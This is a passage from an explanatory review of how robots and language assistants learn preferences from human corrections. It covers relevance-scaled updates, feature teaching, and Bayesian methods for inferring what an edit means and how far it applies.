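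Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, learns one value of η from the whole data set. The robot instead evaluates each push separately, so it can learn fully from one and almost nothing from the next. This suits corrections better because the same person may push the cup down at one moment and away from her body at another.

The two problems also differ in whether the learner's candidates include a correct one. In the regression problem, the right curve was among the candidates and only the assumption about noise was wrong, so slower learning could help the method find it. A robot with no feature for the person's body has no correct candidate to find. If she pushes the arm away ten times and each push raises the weight on height by 0.04, the total is 0.4 again. Discounting her pushes delays the mistake, and prevents it only if the robot ignores them almost completely.

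### Tests with real pushes

Bobu and colleagues first checked whether β separates relevant pushes from irrelevant ones. They asked 12 people to correct a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a cup, with one push per movement. Each task was to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. The robot did not learn during these trials. Afterwards, the researchers recomputed β as if the robot knew about only some of the features, so the same push could count as relevant in one calculation and irrelevant in another.

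Relevant pushes had significantly higher values of β (p = 0.0017) than irrelevant pushes, whose average was close to 0. Irrelevant pushes still noticeably changed the features the robot knew about, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false from them.

This is a difference between averages. β varied widely among the relevant pushes, which Bobu and colleagues attribute to differences in how well people pushed. They do not report how often the robot would misjudge a single push, which matters more to someone standing next to it than the average does.

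They then tested the whole method with 12 people who had never used the robot. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In each pair, the robot had a feature for the property that needed correcting (height or angle) in one task but not in the other. Everyone did all four tasks twice, once with the ordinary rule and once with the relevance-scaled one, without knowing how either worked. They showed participants the path to teach so that everyone had the same goal.

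| Relevance-scaled learning compared with the ordinary rule | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret: how far the robot's path was from the desired one | No detectable difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower (p = 0.001) |
| How far the weights wandered during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Less (p = 0.0025) |

The second measure, which the 2020 paper reports in full, detects a fault that regret can miss. In one of the paper's examples, the robot knows only about distance from the table, and a person keeps correcting it to hold the cup upright. Under the ordinary rule, the weight on that distance swings back and forth and the arm's path oscillates, but the path stays smooth when the robot estimates β.

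Participants also reported significantly less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046), meaning that they had less to undo and the robot spoiled fewer things it had been doing correctly. They did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, since the method stops the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it what the person meant.

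The result for missing features is fairly convincing for this kind of task. The evidence that caution does no harm when the robot does have the feature is weaker. The study found no sign of a difference (p = 0.9991), but 12 people are too few to rule out a modest loss. Ten of the 12 had technical backgrounds, all were between 18 and 30, and each task involved a single fault that the researchers had pointed out. The robot also had perfect information about where the objects and the person were.

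### Tests with whole demonstrations

The 2020 paper applied the full joint belief to demonstrations in which 12 people guided the arm, holding a cup of coffee, from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The third of the four scenarios below is the one mentioned earlier, where some people's paths also happened to avoid the laptop.

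| What people were demonstrating | Did the robot have the feature? | From one demonstration | From all 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | Right preference, high confidence, for 10 of the 12 people | Right preference, lower confidence |
| Keep away from my body | No | No preference stands out, low confidence | The same, more strongly |
| Keep away from my body, from a different starting point | No | Some paths gave high confidence in the laptop explanation, others low confidence in everything | Laptop explanation slightly ahead, low confidence |
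| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several preferences fit, none clearly | Right preference, reasonably high confidence |

In the laptop scenario, two people brought the cup too close to the laptop. Pooling their demonstrations with the rest lowered β from about 100 to about 1, yet the robot became more certain which preference was right. So β and certainty about θ can move in opposite directions. Here, the pooled demonstrations gave good evidence both of what people wanted and that they didn't always manage to show it.

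The last row shows a different kind of failure. The designers measured closeness to the table by summing the cup's distance from it along the whole path, so the best demonstration by that measure drops the cup to the tabletop at once and then slides it along. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looks smoother and more natural. A single demonstration therefore matched the robot's feature poorly, even though the robot had the right feature and people were doing what the researchers had asked.

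More data helped in both of the difficult scenarios. When demonstrations of keeping away from the body started from the new position, some went straight past the laptop, which weakened the false explanation. Bobu and colleagues see more data as the only solution for richer hypothesis spaces too, because some wrong preference may explain any single input, but eventually no wrong preference will explain all of them. This is reasonable, but it doesn't much help a robot that has received only one push. The pooled demonstrations also came from 12 people, and a single user who always starts from the same place may never provide that variety.

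### Clumsy, or correcting something else?

A low β shows that the push was an inefficient way to change any feature the robot knows about. The person may have been trying to change something else, or she may have pushed badly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing preference from a wrong model of how people push.

In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a robot that had every feature it needed, so any push it discounted was one it should have learned from. Their team included Andrea Bajcsy, who had also worked on the original method. They point out that with a very noisy user, a robot using this method may never change its weights.

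Their alternative keeps the ordinary online rule and adds an adjustment computed by a neural network. They train the network in advance on simulated people who push inaccurately, so that a wider range of pushes moves the estimate towards the right preference. For this training, the designers must list preferences that people are likely to have. An inaccurate push then counts as evidence for the nearest plausible preference, whereas the relevance-scaled rule would discount it.

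Twelve people taught a real robot arm three tasks with StROL, with the relevance method, and with the rule that changes only one feature per correction. StROL had significantly lower regret and needed less correction time than the other two. With the two older methods, some people spent a long time correcting the robot and still got a poor result, and some gave up after a few corrections.

These results seem to contradict the finding that caution does no harm when the robot has the right features. The tasks may partly explain the difference. In the 2018 study, people corrected one fault at a time, while Mehta and colleagues asked people to teach three or four weights together, such as keeping the cup low, upright and away from a pitcher. If people combined these aims in one push, the push would have looked inefficient for each aim.

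The comparison also somewhat favoured StROL, because its list of likely preferences included the right answers to two of the three tasks and the other methods had no such list. In a simulation where that list was wrong, StROL did no better than the relevance method (p = 0.31). The user study shows that a robot can discourage its users by discounting their pushes. The 2018 study could hardly have found this, because its tasks were simpler and its number of rounds was fixed. But the user study also left out the ordinary online rule, so it does not show that people would have been better off with a robot that learned from everything.

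A sincere correction might also look inefficient because, as Wang and Fitzgerald note, the corrected path may only be an acceptable recovery from where the robot had got to, not the path the person would ideally have chosen. Someone who grabs an arm just before it hits a vase will push in whatever direction is available. Their data set covers ten times as many people as either study of live learning described here. Data on that scale could show how much β varies from person to person, which 12 participants cannot. If some users have low β values even when they correct features the robot knows about, the robot should compare each new push with that user's own earlier ones.

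### Ignoring a push does not satisfy it

If the robot recognizes that it hasn't understood why the woman pushed its arm away from her body, and carries on as planned, it avoids learning a wrong preference, but its arm is still too close to her.

Bobu and colleagues suggest different responses for different settings. A robot carrying something with a person could stop and ask for clarification whenever β is low under every preference it considers. They think it may be appropriate for a robot that works alone and is corrected only occasionally to dismiss the push and continue. That seems hard to defend when the person may be protecting herself. A robot could also plan with its whole belief, prioritizing the parts of the task it is most confident about. The experiments tested only the smaller update, so they don't show which of these responses people would prefer.

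Bobu and colleagues present the method as a complement to richer models with more features. They argue that every model will leave out something that somebody cares about, and that a robot which keeps expanding its model risks fitting it too closely to the latest input. In the 2018 paper, they also call the method a first step and say that a robot should ideally work out what it is missing.

### Teaching the robot the missing feature

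In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues proposed that a robot that cannot explain a correction should ask the person to teach it the missing feature. The same team described the method more fully in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022). If β falls below a threshold, the robot asks for "feature traces". To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person puts the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until she is comfortable. She does this several times, in different directions and from different heights.

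She never has to give a number. The robot assumes only that the feature gets weaker along each trace, so every earlier position should score higher than every later one. A trace with 31 recorded positions, the average in their experiments, gives 465 such pairs. A small neural network φ learns to score positions so that they come out in the right order, using

P(s scores higher than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

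The training also moves the values at the start of every trace towards one shared high value and those at the end towards one shared low value. The robot then adds the new feature with a weight of zero and updates that weight using the push it could not explain, a correction the earlier method would have wasted.

When an expert taught features on a real robot arm, four traces were enough for simple ones, such as distance from the table or the laptop. A more complicated feature, not passing between two objects, needed many more. Twelve newcomers taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to random ones.

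The researchers also compared the method with a neural network that learned the whole preference directly from demonstrations. When the robot lacked one feature, the method used features taught by newcomers and learned the preference more accurately than the network, even though the network had expert demonstrations from the real arm. The method had no reliable advantage when the robot had to build the preference entirely from features that newcomers had taught.

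These tests leave out some of what would happen in a kitchen. The researchers told participants which feature to teach, but a person who has just pushed a robot away has to work that out herself. If she wants comfort, she may not know how to demonstrate it. After one push, the robot also asks her for ten careful movements, which are pointless if β was low only because she pushed clumsily. A badly taught feature can make the robot perform worse than before. Bobu and colleagues suggest recomputing β with the new feature included to check whether it explains the correction, but they had not tried this.

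Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, avoid learning separate features. Their robot learns to rate its situation directly, and treats any features the designers supply as extra inputs. When one or more features were missing, it did better than feature teaching, even when feature teaching used ten traces for each missing feature. However, all the teaching came from a simulated person who knew the correct answer, so it lacked the clumsiness that makes corrections hard to interpret. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues argue that learning everything at once takes a lot of varied data, because many preferences can explain the same few examples. Neither team's tests show which approach would need less work from an ordinary user.

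Both approaches can only learn from what the robot senses. Ngui and colleagues tried to teach a robot to avoid a laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. The 2022 method's feature-learning network receives positions but no information about lids, so it learned the same thing for both cups. Two models that received a description of each object had close to zero error for the closed cup, but the researchers had entered those descriptions by hand, so someone still had to anticipate that lids might matter.

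A robot can also have a feature but too little evidence of how the person feels about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built a system that looks for features people have not demonstrated well enough, describes the uncertain ones in ordinary language, and requests demonstrations that address them. In simulation and with people using a real robot arm, this recovered preferences significantly better than requesting demonstrations at random. It could help with the cup that people lowered too gradually, because the robot had the right feature but weak evidence. The woman whose robot has no feature for her body would still have to teach it one.

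## Applying the same caution in a language assistant

A robot can detect that it has not understood a correction because it has only a few possible explanations to consider. In the coffee demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues gave their robot three features, and corrections from a person who cared about something else often matched none of them. Their method also needs a measure of the person's effort and a learning rate that the robot can lower. An assistant that drafts emails does not come with a short list of features, a measure of effort or an adjustable learning rate.

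### Features, effort and a learning rate

A language model asked why a user halved an email will nearly always give an answer. CIPHER, the method that Gao and colleagues tested, relies on this. When an edit exceeds a set size, CIPHER asks the model for the preference that "best explains" the edit and stores the answer. For smaller edits, it keeps the preference it was already using. The size of the edit therefore determines whether CIPHER learns, and it stores the model's best explanation in the same way whether that explanation is good or bad.

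Finding an explanation that fits is weak evidence of understanding. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) defines a check for whether a hypothesis is consistent with some feedback, and stresses that passing it only means the feedback doesn't contradict the hypothesis. If someone guesses that a coin will land heads and hears "match", that rules out a coin that never lands heads. A fair coin and almost any biased coin would still pass the check.

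The evidence is even weaker when a model writes the explanation after seeing the edit. "This user wants the second and fourth paragraphs removed" fits the halved email perfectly, but nobody would have proposed it before the edit. The robot's list of possible preferences was fixed before the push, so each preference spread its probability over all the pushes the person might make.

Bayes' rule can handle invented explanations if they start with a suitably low probability. Suppose a preference for short emails gives this edit a probability of 0.2. The tailor-made explanation gives it a probability of 1, but is one of 1,000 that the model could just as easily have written. If the preference for short emails starts out as likely as all 1,000 tailor-made explanations combined, then after the edit it is 200 times as likely as the one that fits. An assistant that considered only fit would choose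 the tailor-made explanation.

Effort doesn't carry over well to text either. The usual substitute is edit distance, the smallest number of words or word fragments that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version. Cutting a 240-word email to 120 words takes at least 120 deletions, and the user made exactly 120, so if the assistant tested whether the edit was about length, it would find no wasted effort. The estimate of β, which divides by the wasted effort, would be infinite. It would also be infinite if the user had been removing prices, or things the client had already heard by phone, because any edit made up only of deletions shortens the text without wasted effort. The test that protects the robot therefore wouldn't show the assistant when length was the wrong explanation.

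Edit distance is also a poor guide to what users think of a draft. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had 30 people rate AI-written summaries and then revise them for a particular audience. The correlation between rating and edit distance was only −0.32. Someone might have left a summary alone because it was good or because they couldn't be bothered to revise it. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, found that edit distance was almost unrelated to how accurately a system had inferred a simulated user's preferences, with correlations of 0.01 and −0.11 on their benchmark. The correlation was as high as 0.73 when a language model judged how well the text met each preference.

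The learning rate poses a different problem. The robot can multiply a change in a weight by 0.1, but a stored note such as "prefers short emails" is either in the assistant's input or not. A developer could soften the note to "may prefer short emails", but that wouldn't guarantee that the drafts shrink by only a tenth as much. Bobu and colleagues also learned what a low β looked like from recorded pushes whose purpose they knew. An assistant's developers would need a comparable collection of edits with known reasons.

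No published trial appears to have tested β-style caution in a language assistant. Such a trial would compare an assistant that learns less from edits that its candidate preferences explain poorly with one that learns equally from every edit. Researchers have built methods that each provide one of the missing components.

### A short list of things to care about

One way to make a poor fit detectable again is to go back to a short list of features, learned from data this time. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that people's tastes in answers differ along a few shared dimensions. They score an answer y to a prompt x for user i as

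r_i(x, y) = λ_i · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of base rewards, which are the same for everyone, and λ_i is the list of weights for one user. This is the robot's weighted sum again. The probability that the user prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

σ(r_i(x, y₁) − r_i(x, y₂))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a large positive difference into nearly 1. It is the noisily rational model of the user, applied to a choice between two options.

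A neural network learns the base rewards from many users' choices between the same pairs of answers. For a new user, the system keeps the base rewards fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes 10 to 20 choices. The researchers had GPT-4 label what the base rewards measured, and the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". In one data set, using more than six base rewards brought little improvement.

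Shenfeld and colleagues then tested the system on 28 volunteers. For each of 30 prompts, the volunteers chose between two answers. The system learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version personalized with those weights. The volunteers preferred the personalized version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is a good result for so little data, especially as the base rewards came entirely from simulated users. But a choice between finished answers is easier to interpret than an edit, and the researchers did not study people who cared about something the base rewards left out.

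The method might already provide some of the caution that β does. Bobu and colleagues had to fix the overall size of the weights, which is interchangeable with β, but Shenfeld and colleagues leave it free. A user whose choices follow none of the base rewards should therefore end up with weights near zero, and the assistant would hardly personalize its answers. Nobody has checked whether small weights work as a warning sign. They can also mean that the user has made only a few choices, because the method pulls weights towards zero to keep its estimates stable.

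An assistant with a short list of base rewards can also repeat the robot's original mistake. If it had a base reward for conciseness but none for prices, it would interpret the halved email as a preference for conciseness, and that interpretation would appear to fit the correction extremely well.

### The halved email in numbers

Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, use the same kind of weighted sum but change how the system updates its beliefs. Their method, AMPLe, keeps a probability for every possible set of weights, which they call a profile. When the user chooses one answer over another, AMPLe multiplies the probability of each profile w by

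L = (1 − 2γ) σ(β w · Δr) + γ

and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Δr is the list of differences between the chosen and rejected answers on each attribute, such as helpfulness or humour. β is a fixed setting here, not an estimate of how well the system understood the choice, and Oh and colleagues set it to infinity. A profile that agrees with the user's choice is then worth 1 − γ, and one that disagrees is worth γ.

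With an ordinary β, profiles with extreme weights gain the most from each choice because they predict it most strongly, a bias similar to the fault in the approximate model of a push. An infinite β corrects this because only the direction of a profile's prediction then matters. A positive γ ensures that one careless choice can't rule out the user's true profile. Oh and colleagues prove that their estimate converges on the true profile, and that the ordinary update with randomly chosen questions may not.

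We can apply this to the halved email by treating the edit as a choice of the short version over the draft, and replacing the numerical profiles with five preferences in words. With γ at 0.1, a preference that favours the short version gets a multiplier of 0.9, one that favours the draft gets 0.1, and one that favours neither gets 0.5. The last column shows what happens if the user later halves an email to a colleague that contained no prices.

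| Candidate preference | Before | Multiplier | After the client email | After the colleague email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short emails to everyone | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Short emails to clients, full ones to colleagues | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| No prices | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Full detail for everyone | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| No lasting preference | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

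The multipliers add up to 3.3, and 0.9 divided by 3.3 is 0.27. "No lasting preference" covers one-off reasons, such as the client's phone call. Its multiplier is only 0.5 because, although the phone call fully explains the edit in hindsight, a user with no lasting preference might equally well have added something.

After one edit, the assistant has some reason to shorten its next email to a client, since the two preferences that call for this have a combined probability of 0.55. Only one of them, with a probability of 0.27, also calls for shorter emails to colleagues. The second edit distinguishes between these two preferences.

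The same arithmetic keeps the assistant from changing its beliefs after a correction that none of its candidate preferences explains. Suppose its list contained only the three preferences that had a multiplier of 0.9, and the user added two paragraphs about prices to an email to a client. Each preference would get a multiplier of 0.1, and rescaling would return all three to their previous probabilities. The robot's beliefs stayed unchanged in the same way when β was 0.

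The assistant could also detect the problem by averaging the multipliers, weighted by the current probabilities, before it rescales. The average is 0.66 for the halved email and 0.1, the lowest possible value, for the added paragraphs. This average corresponds to P(push) in the robot's calculation. Oh and colleagues also compute it, but use it to choose which pair of answers to show the user next.

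γ could serve as the missing learning rate. If it were 0.3, the halved email would raise the first three preferences only to 0.24, and at 0.5 the assistant would learn nothing. AMPLe uses one value of γ for every choice. An assistant that raised γ for edits it had reason to doubt would come close to the robot's scaled update, but this is a proposal that Oh and colleagues did not test.

They tested only the fixed version, with simulated users, and people did not judge the results. Answers personalized with AMPLe won 84% of comparisons against answers from a version that chose its questions in a similar way but used the ordinary update. Changing γ between 0.1 and 0.3 made little difference when the simulated user never made mistakes. The method also assumes that a user has the same profile in every context, so in its original form it couldn't represent a preference for short emails that applies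 only when writing to clients.

The table doesn't show the hardest step, which is deciding what each preference implies about an edit. A language model would probably have to do this, and it could get it wrong. If the true preference is missing but another happens to fit, the average multiplier stays high and there is no sign of a problem.

### Testing an explanation on something new

A model can tailor an explanation to an edit it has already seen, so it is better to test the explanation on text that wasn't used to produce it. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' method, PROSE, does this with the user's earlier writing. It drafts a text from an inferred description of the user's preferences, compares the draft with what the user wrote, and revises the description. It then splits the description into single preferences, such as "use emojis", and has a language model score how strongly each relevant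 earlier sample supports each one, from −2 to 2. It drops any preference whose average score is too low.

When GPT-4o simulated the users, PROSE improved the quality of generated writing by 33% over CIPHER. In the email example, PROSE would probably drop "write short emails" if the user's previous emails to clients had all been long. This check is sensible, but it would also remove a real preference the user had only just formed.

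In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li, Jiang and Li (2026) present TRACE, a method that learns from feedback explaining what was wrong with an answer, such as a requirement it failed to meet. TRACE commits to a new interpretation only if the feedback on repeated further attempts does not contradict it. On RecMovie, one of six test tasks, a version of TRACE succeeded 73% of the time within 20 attempts and 86% within 60, compared with 42% and 48% for the best prompting methods given the same feedback. TRACE is probably the closest relative of the robot's caution in work on language feedback, though TRACE delays learning, while the robot reduces how much it learns. TRACE also needs too many attempts for tasks like writing an email, where a user won't read 20 drafts.

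An assistant could instead predict the user's next correction and then check whether it was right. The colleague email in the table allows a small check of this kind, because the candidate preferences disagreed about what the user would do with it. A test of a simulated user by Zhou and colleagues suggests how hard such predictions are. They gave the simulator a profile of each user's preferences, which an assistant would have to infer, and compared its corrections with those of five real researchers over 790 judgements. The simulator caught 95% of the cases that called for a correction, and 86% of its corrections were warranted, but its feedback captured the preference behind the researcher's correction only 67% of the time. An assistant judged only on whether it foresaw corrections might therefore do well while misunderstanding the reasons for them.

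A less demanding approach is to ask the model for, say, twenty explanations of the same edit and see how many agree. If twelve are "short emails" and eight are "no prices", the assistant has a reason to wait before storing either. This remains a proposal, since none of the systems described so far does it. Agreement would show only that the model is consistent, because all twenty explanations would share its blind spots. They could also easily agree on a description that is accurate but doesn't improve later output. In the study by Gröner and Chiou, GPT-4o correctly noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but it recorded very little about which parts people had removed or why, and its later summaries got no shorter.

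The same study is a reason to be careful with results from simulated users. When GPT-4o played the user, both methods that learned from edits needed only one edit to beat a baseline that learned nothing. With people, one method brought no significant improvement over ten summaries. The other did, but only eight people used it, and they all seemed to have cut sentences with little rewording, so Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method had provided a benefit. The simulated users rewrote summaries more thoroughly and consistently than people did, which made their preferences easier to infer. Their edited versions for children averaged 157 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 88 for people. The study was small, used simplified versions of both methods, and excluded many participants for rushing or leaving the first summary unchanged, so it doesn't show what the best methods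 can do. But an edit like the halved email, which only removes text, seems to be typical of real users and is much less informative than the edits in most of these experiments.

### Can a language model keep track of several possible preferences?

An assistant that weighs several explanations of an edit needs a way to store and update their probabilities. A separate program can do this, as in AMPLe, or the language model could try to do it itself.

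*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a task much like the flight-booking games described earlier. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user wanted. The user gives fixed weights to departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The researchers compared two copies of a small model, Gemma-2 9B. They further trained one on the recommendations, including the wrong ones, of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, and the other on the flights users wanted.

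| | Trained on the Bayesian program's choices | Trained on the true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the same flight as the Bayesian program | 84% | 69% |
| The same, when researchers extracted the model's beliefs and did the remaining calculation exactly | 86% | 78% |
| Changed or kept its recommendation correctly after researchers altered its beliefs (chance is about 50%) | 77% | 52% |

Without either kind of training, the model did little better than chance, which is one in three. True answers make worse training material, probably because the evidence in the early rounds isn't enough to identify the right flight. Training on the true answer therefore rewards lucky guesses, whereas the program's choice is the one the evidence supports. The second row suggests that the model trained on true answers had learned more about the user than it applied.

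These results show that a model can learn to carry a belief about someone's preferences from one choice to the next, but the conditions were much easier than those of real corrections. The user cared about four known features, never changed their mind, and by default always picked the best flight. Making one of the user's choices random had no significant effect on either trained model, but three random choices made both significantly worse. Both models also gave their top-ranked flight a higher probability than the Bayesian program did, which is a problem for an assistant that should hold back when it is unsure.

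Newer models can do much of this without special training if they have time to reason. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested several on a game of twenty questions and on identifying invented proteins from experiments. When the models answered immediately, they broke Bayes' rule in both tasks, and their final success rates were at least 30% below those of an exact Bayesian program. Switching on their built-in reasoning closed most of the gap. In the simpler version of the protein task, the reasoning models calculated nearly exact probabilities. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it could only reason, but it matched the Bayesian program once it could write and run code.

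The protein task gave the models the probability of every experimental result under every hypothesis. No one can give an assistant the probability that a person who likes short emails would delete half of a particular draft. In twenty questions, the models estimated the probabilities themselves, but the researchers checked only whether the models were consistent with those estimates. A model could pass that check and still be quite wrong about how people edit.

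Filbry and colleagues also found that models often contradict themselves across separate chats, which is a problem for assistants that talk to the same person over many sessions. They asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 95% with critics. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the 30 scenarios for nearly every model and rule they tested. When they asked the questions in one chat, the contradictions dropped to 10% for Gemini and to a single scenario for Gemma. They recommend keeping an explicit record of the model's beliefs, which would let an assistant keep the same probabilities from one session to the next.

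Even with reasoning, models can put too much weight on new evidence. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose batches of experiments to find, for example, the best protein variant or catalyst. They estimated each model's beliefs from its written reasoning and choice of experiments. All five models overreacted to new results. The first update was the largest and seemed to overwrite most of what the models had previously believed, while later updates were better calibrated.

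If assistants treat corrections the same way, one email that the user cut in half could outweigh everything the assistant already had reason to believe about that user, which is the opposite of conservative learning. The comparison is loose, because a laboratory measurement is direct evidence about what it measures, whereas an edit might have nothing to do with the user's preferences. An assistant should therefore be more careful with edits than with measurements, but the study cannot show whether the models would be.

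Older results suggest the opposite. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured how much a sentence such as "I prefer reading social observers" changed the probability a model gave to Jane Austen, rather than Shakespeare, being the speaker's favourite author. They tested models of up to about 14 billion parameters without assistant training. Larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely, but all of them changed their probabilities too little. For the largest model in each family, the average change was between a third and a half of the change implied by the model's own likelihoods.

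The two studies used different models, tasks and ways of measuring belief, so they don't necessarily conflict. But they rule out a simple fix such as telling every assistant to halve its updates, because an assistant that already learns too little would then learn even less.

It therefore seems safer to keep the probabilities in an ordinary program and use the language model to suggest candidate preferences and judge how well each fits an edit. The calculation in the email table takes a few lines of code. The multipliers of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 are the weak point, because they were chosen for the example. Getting realistic multipliers would require a large set of edits from real people, along with their reasons for making them.

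## Deciding how far a correction applies

An assistant can correctly infer that a user wanted one email shorter and still get the next email wrong if it misjudges which other emails the user would want shorter. It can estimate both the content and the scope of a preference with Bayes' rule by including the scope in each candidate preference, as in the earlier table of email preferences.

### One edit, three scopes

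Suppose the assistant is sure that the user halved the client email because it was too long. It considers three possibilities: the user always wants short emails (probability 0.3), wants short emails to clients (0.3), or found only this one too long (0.4). The user would have been equally likely to halve this email in all three cases. If that likelihood is 0.2, the new probability of "always short" is 0.3 × 0.2 divided by 0.2, which is still 0.3. The other two probabilities don't change either.

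To tell how far a correction applies, the assistant needs evidence beyond the edit itself, such as the second edit in the earlier example, an email the user leaves alone, or something the user says. Every candidate scope includes the email that the user corrected, so even a bigger or clearer edit would not show where the scope ends. The robot's caution would not help either, because situational confidence would be high.

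The robot's online rule shows what can happen when a system learns without that evidence. Suppose the system has two features, the length of an email and the length of an email if it goes to a client. The user's edit lowers both by 120 words, so the rule raises both weights by the same amount. Both weights then penalize length in emails to clients, and one also penalizes it in emails to colleagues. The system would push half as hard for shorter emails to colleagues as for shorter emails to clients, although it has learned nothing about colleagues.

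### What a stated reason adds

Now suppose the user adds that clients read on their phones. The assistant can treat this remark as a second piece of evidence and estimate how likely the user would be to make it if they held each preference.

| Preference | Before the remark | Likelihood of the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Short for clients | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
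| Only this one was too long | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

Multiplying the two middle columns gives 0.015, 0.15 and 0.04. These add up to 0.205, and 0.15 divided by 0.205 is 0.73. The likelihoods are illustrative, but their order is reasonable. Someone who wanted every email short would have little reason to mention clients' phones, and someone who objected to a single email would be more likely to mention something about that email.

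After the remark, the assistant's probability that the next client email should be short rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and its probability that the next email to a colleague should be short falls from 0.3 to 0.07.

A reason can also suggest a scope not on the list. If phones are the problem, a travelling colleague may also need a short email, and a client who always prints emails may not. An assistant limited to the three original preferences would still assign a probability of only 0.07 to a short email being right for the travelling colleague. The assistant should therefore use the reason to propose new candidates ("short for anyone reading on a phone") as well as to choose among the old ones.

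Researchers do not seem to have measured how much a stated reason helps an assistant judge how far a correction applies when the assistant stores notes rather than learning through further training. The size of the shift in the table is only as reliable as the table's likelihoods.

### Four places to apply the lesson

The assistant could shorten every email from now on, only those in similar contexts, only those about the same project, or only this one. To compare these choices, suppose the user's next ten emails are two to the same client about the same project, two to other clients, and six to colleagues.

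| What the assistant does | Expected emails of the wrong length, no reason given | With the remark about phones |
|---|---|---|
| Shortens everything | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Shortens emails to all clients | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Shortens emails in this client's project | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Discards the lesson | 4.2 | 3.7 |

For example, an assistant that discards the lesson gets all ten emails wrong if the user always wants short ones, four wrong if the user wants short ones only for clients, and none wrong otherwise. Weighting these counts by their probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 gives an expected 4.2 wrong emails.

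Shortening everything is the worst choice in both columns, yet a stored note such as "prefers short emails" has that effect. The other three choices perform similarly until the user gives a reason. Acting on the single most probable preference would also be a mistake. Before the user gives a reason, that preference is "only this one was too long", so the assistant would not apply the correction to later emails, although shortening emails to clients would cause fewer errors.

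These figures are based on the assumption that an email that is too short is no worse than one that is too long. If a missing detail could lose the client, the assistant should require more evidence before it shortens anything.

### Looking for similar situations

Gao and colleagues designed CIPHER, an implementation of their broader PRELUDE framework, to apply preferences in similar contexts. When a new document arrives, CIPHER turns its text into a list of numbers and finds the earlier documents with the most similar lists. It takes the preferences stored with, say, the five nearest, uses a language model to merge them into one description, and adds that description to the instructions for the new draft. The similarity between documents determines where a preference applies, so nobody has to define its scope.

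They tested this on 200 documents for each of two tasks. In the summarizing task, their simulated user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages, a playful story for news articles, a tweet with emojis for abstracts of scientific papers, and so on. The assistant never learned which source a document came from. The table shows the simulated user's total editing, in tokens.

| | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
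| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything, updated after each edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Assistant told the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

On summaries, learning one preference and applying it everywhere was worse than learning nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that drafts written to the wrong preference were further from what the user wanted than neutral drafts would have been. CIPHER reduced editing by almost a third on summaries and by 73% on emails. However, the preference it applied was closer to the correct one than to those for other sources in only about half of the summaries, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

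CIPHER appears to have applied some of what it learned from one kind of document to another. In examples from the beginning, middle and end of a run, the preference it inferred for paper abstracts included bullet points, which the simulated user wanted only for Wikipedia pages.

Seven people also compared a small set of CIPHER's summaries with those of the best competing method, which showed the model past edits without describing any preference. They favoured CIPHER's summaries in 73.3% of cases, but in only 23.7% when the other summaries came from an assistant that knew the true preference.

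The test suited a method based on similarity, because the simulated user's preferences depended on the type of document, and documents of the same type tend to read alike. But emails to a client and a colleague about the same contract might also read almost alike, and the user could want them at quite different lengths. CIPHER also has no way to mark an edit as a one-off, so it may apply the resulting preference whenever a similar document comes up.

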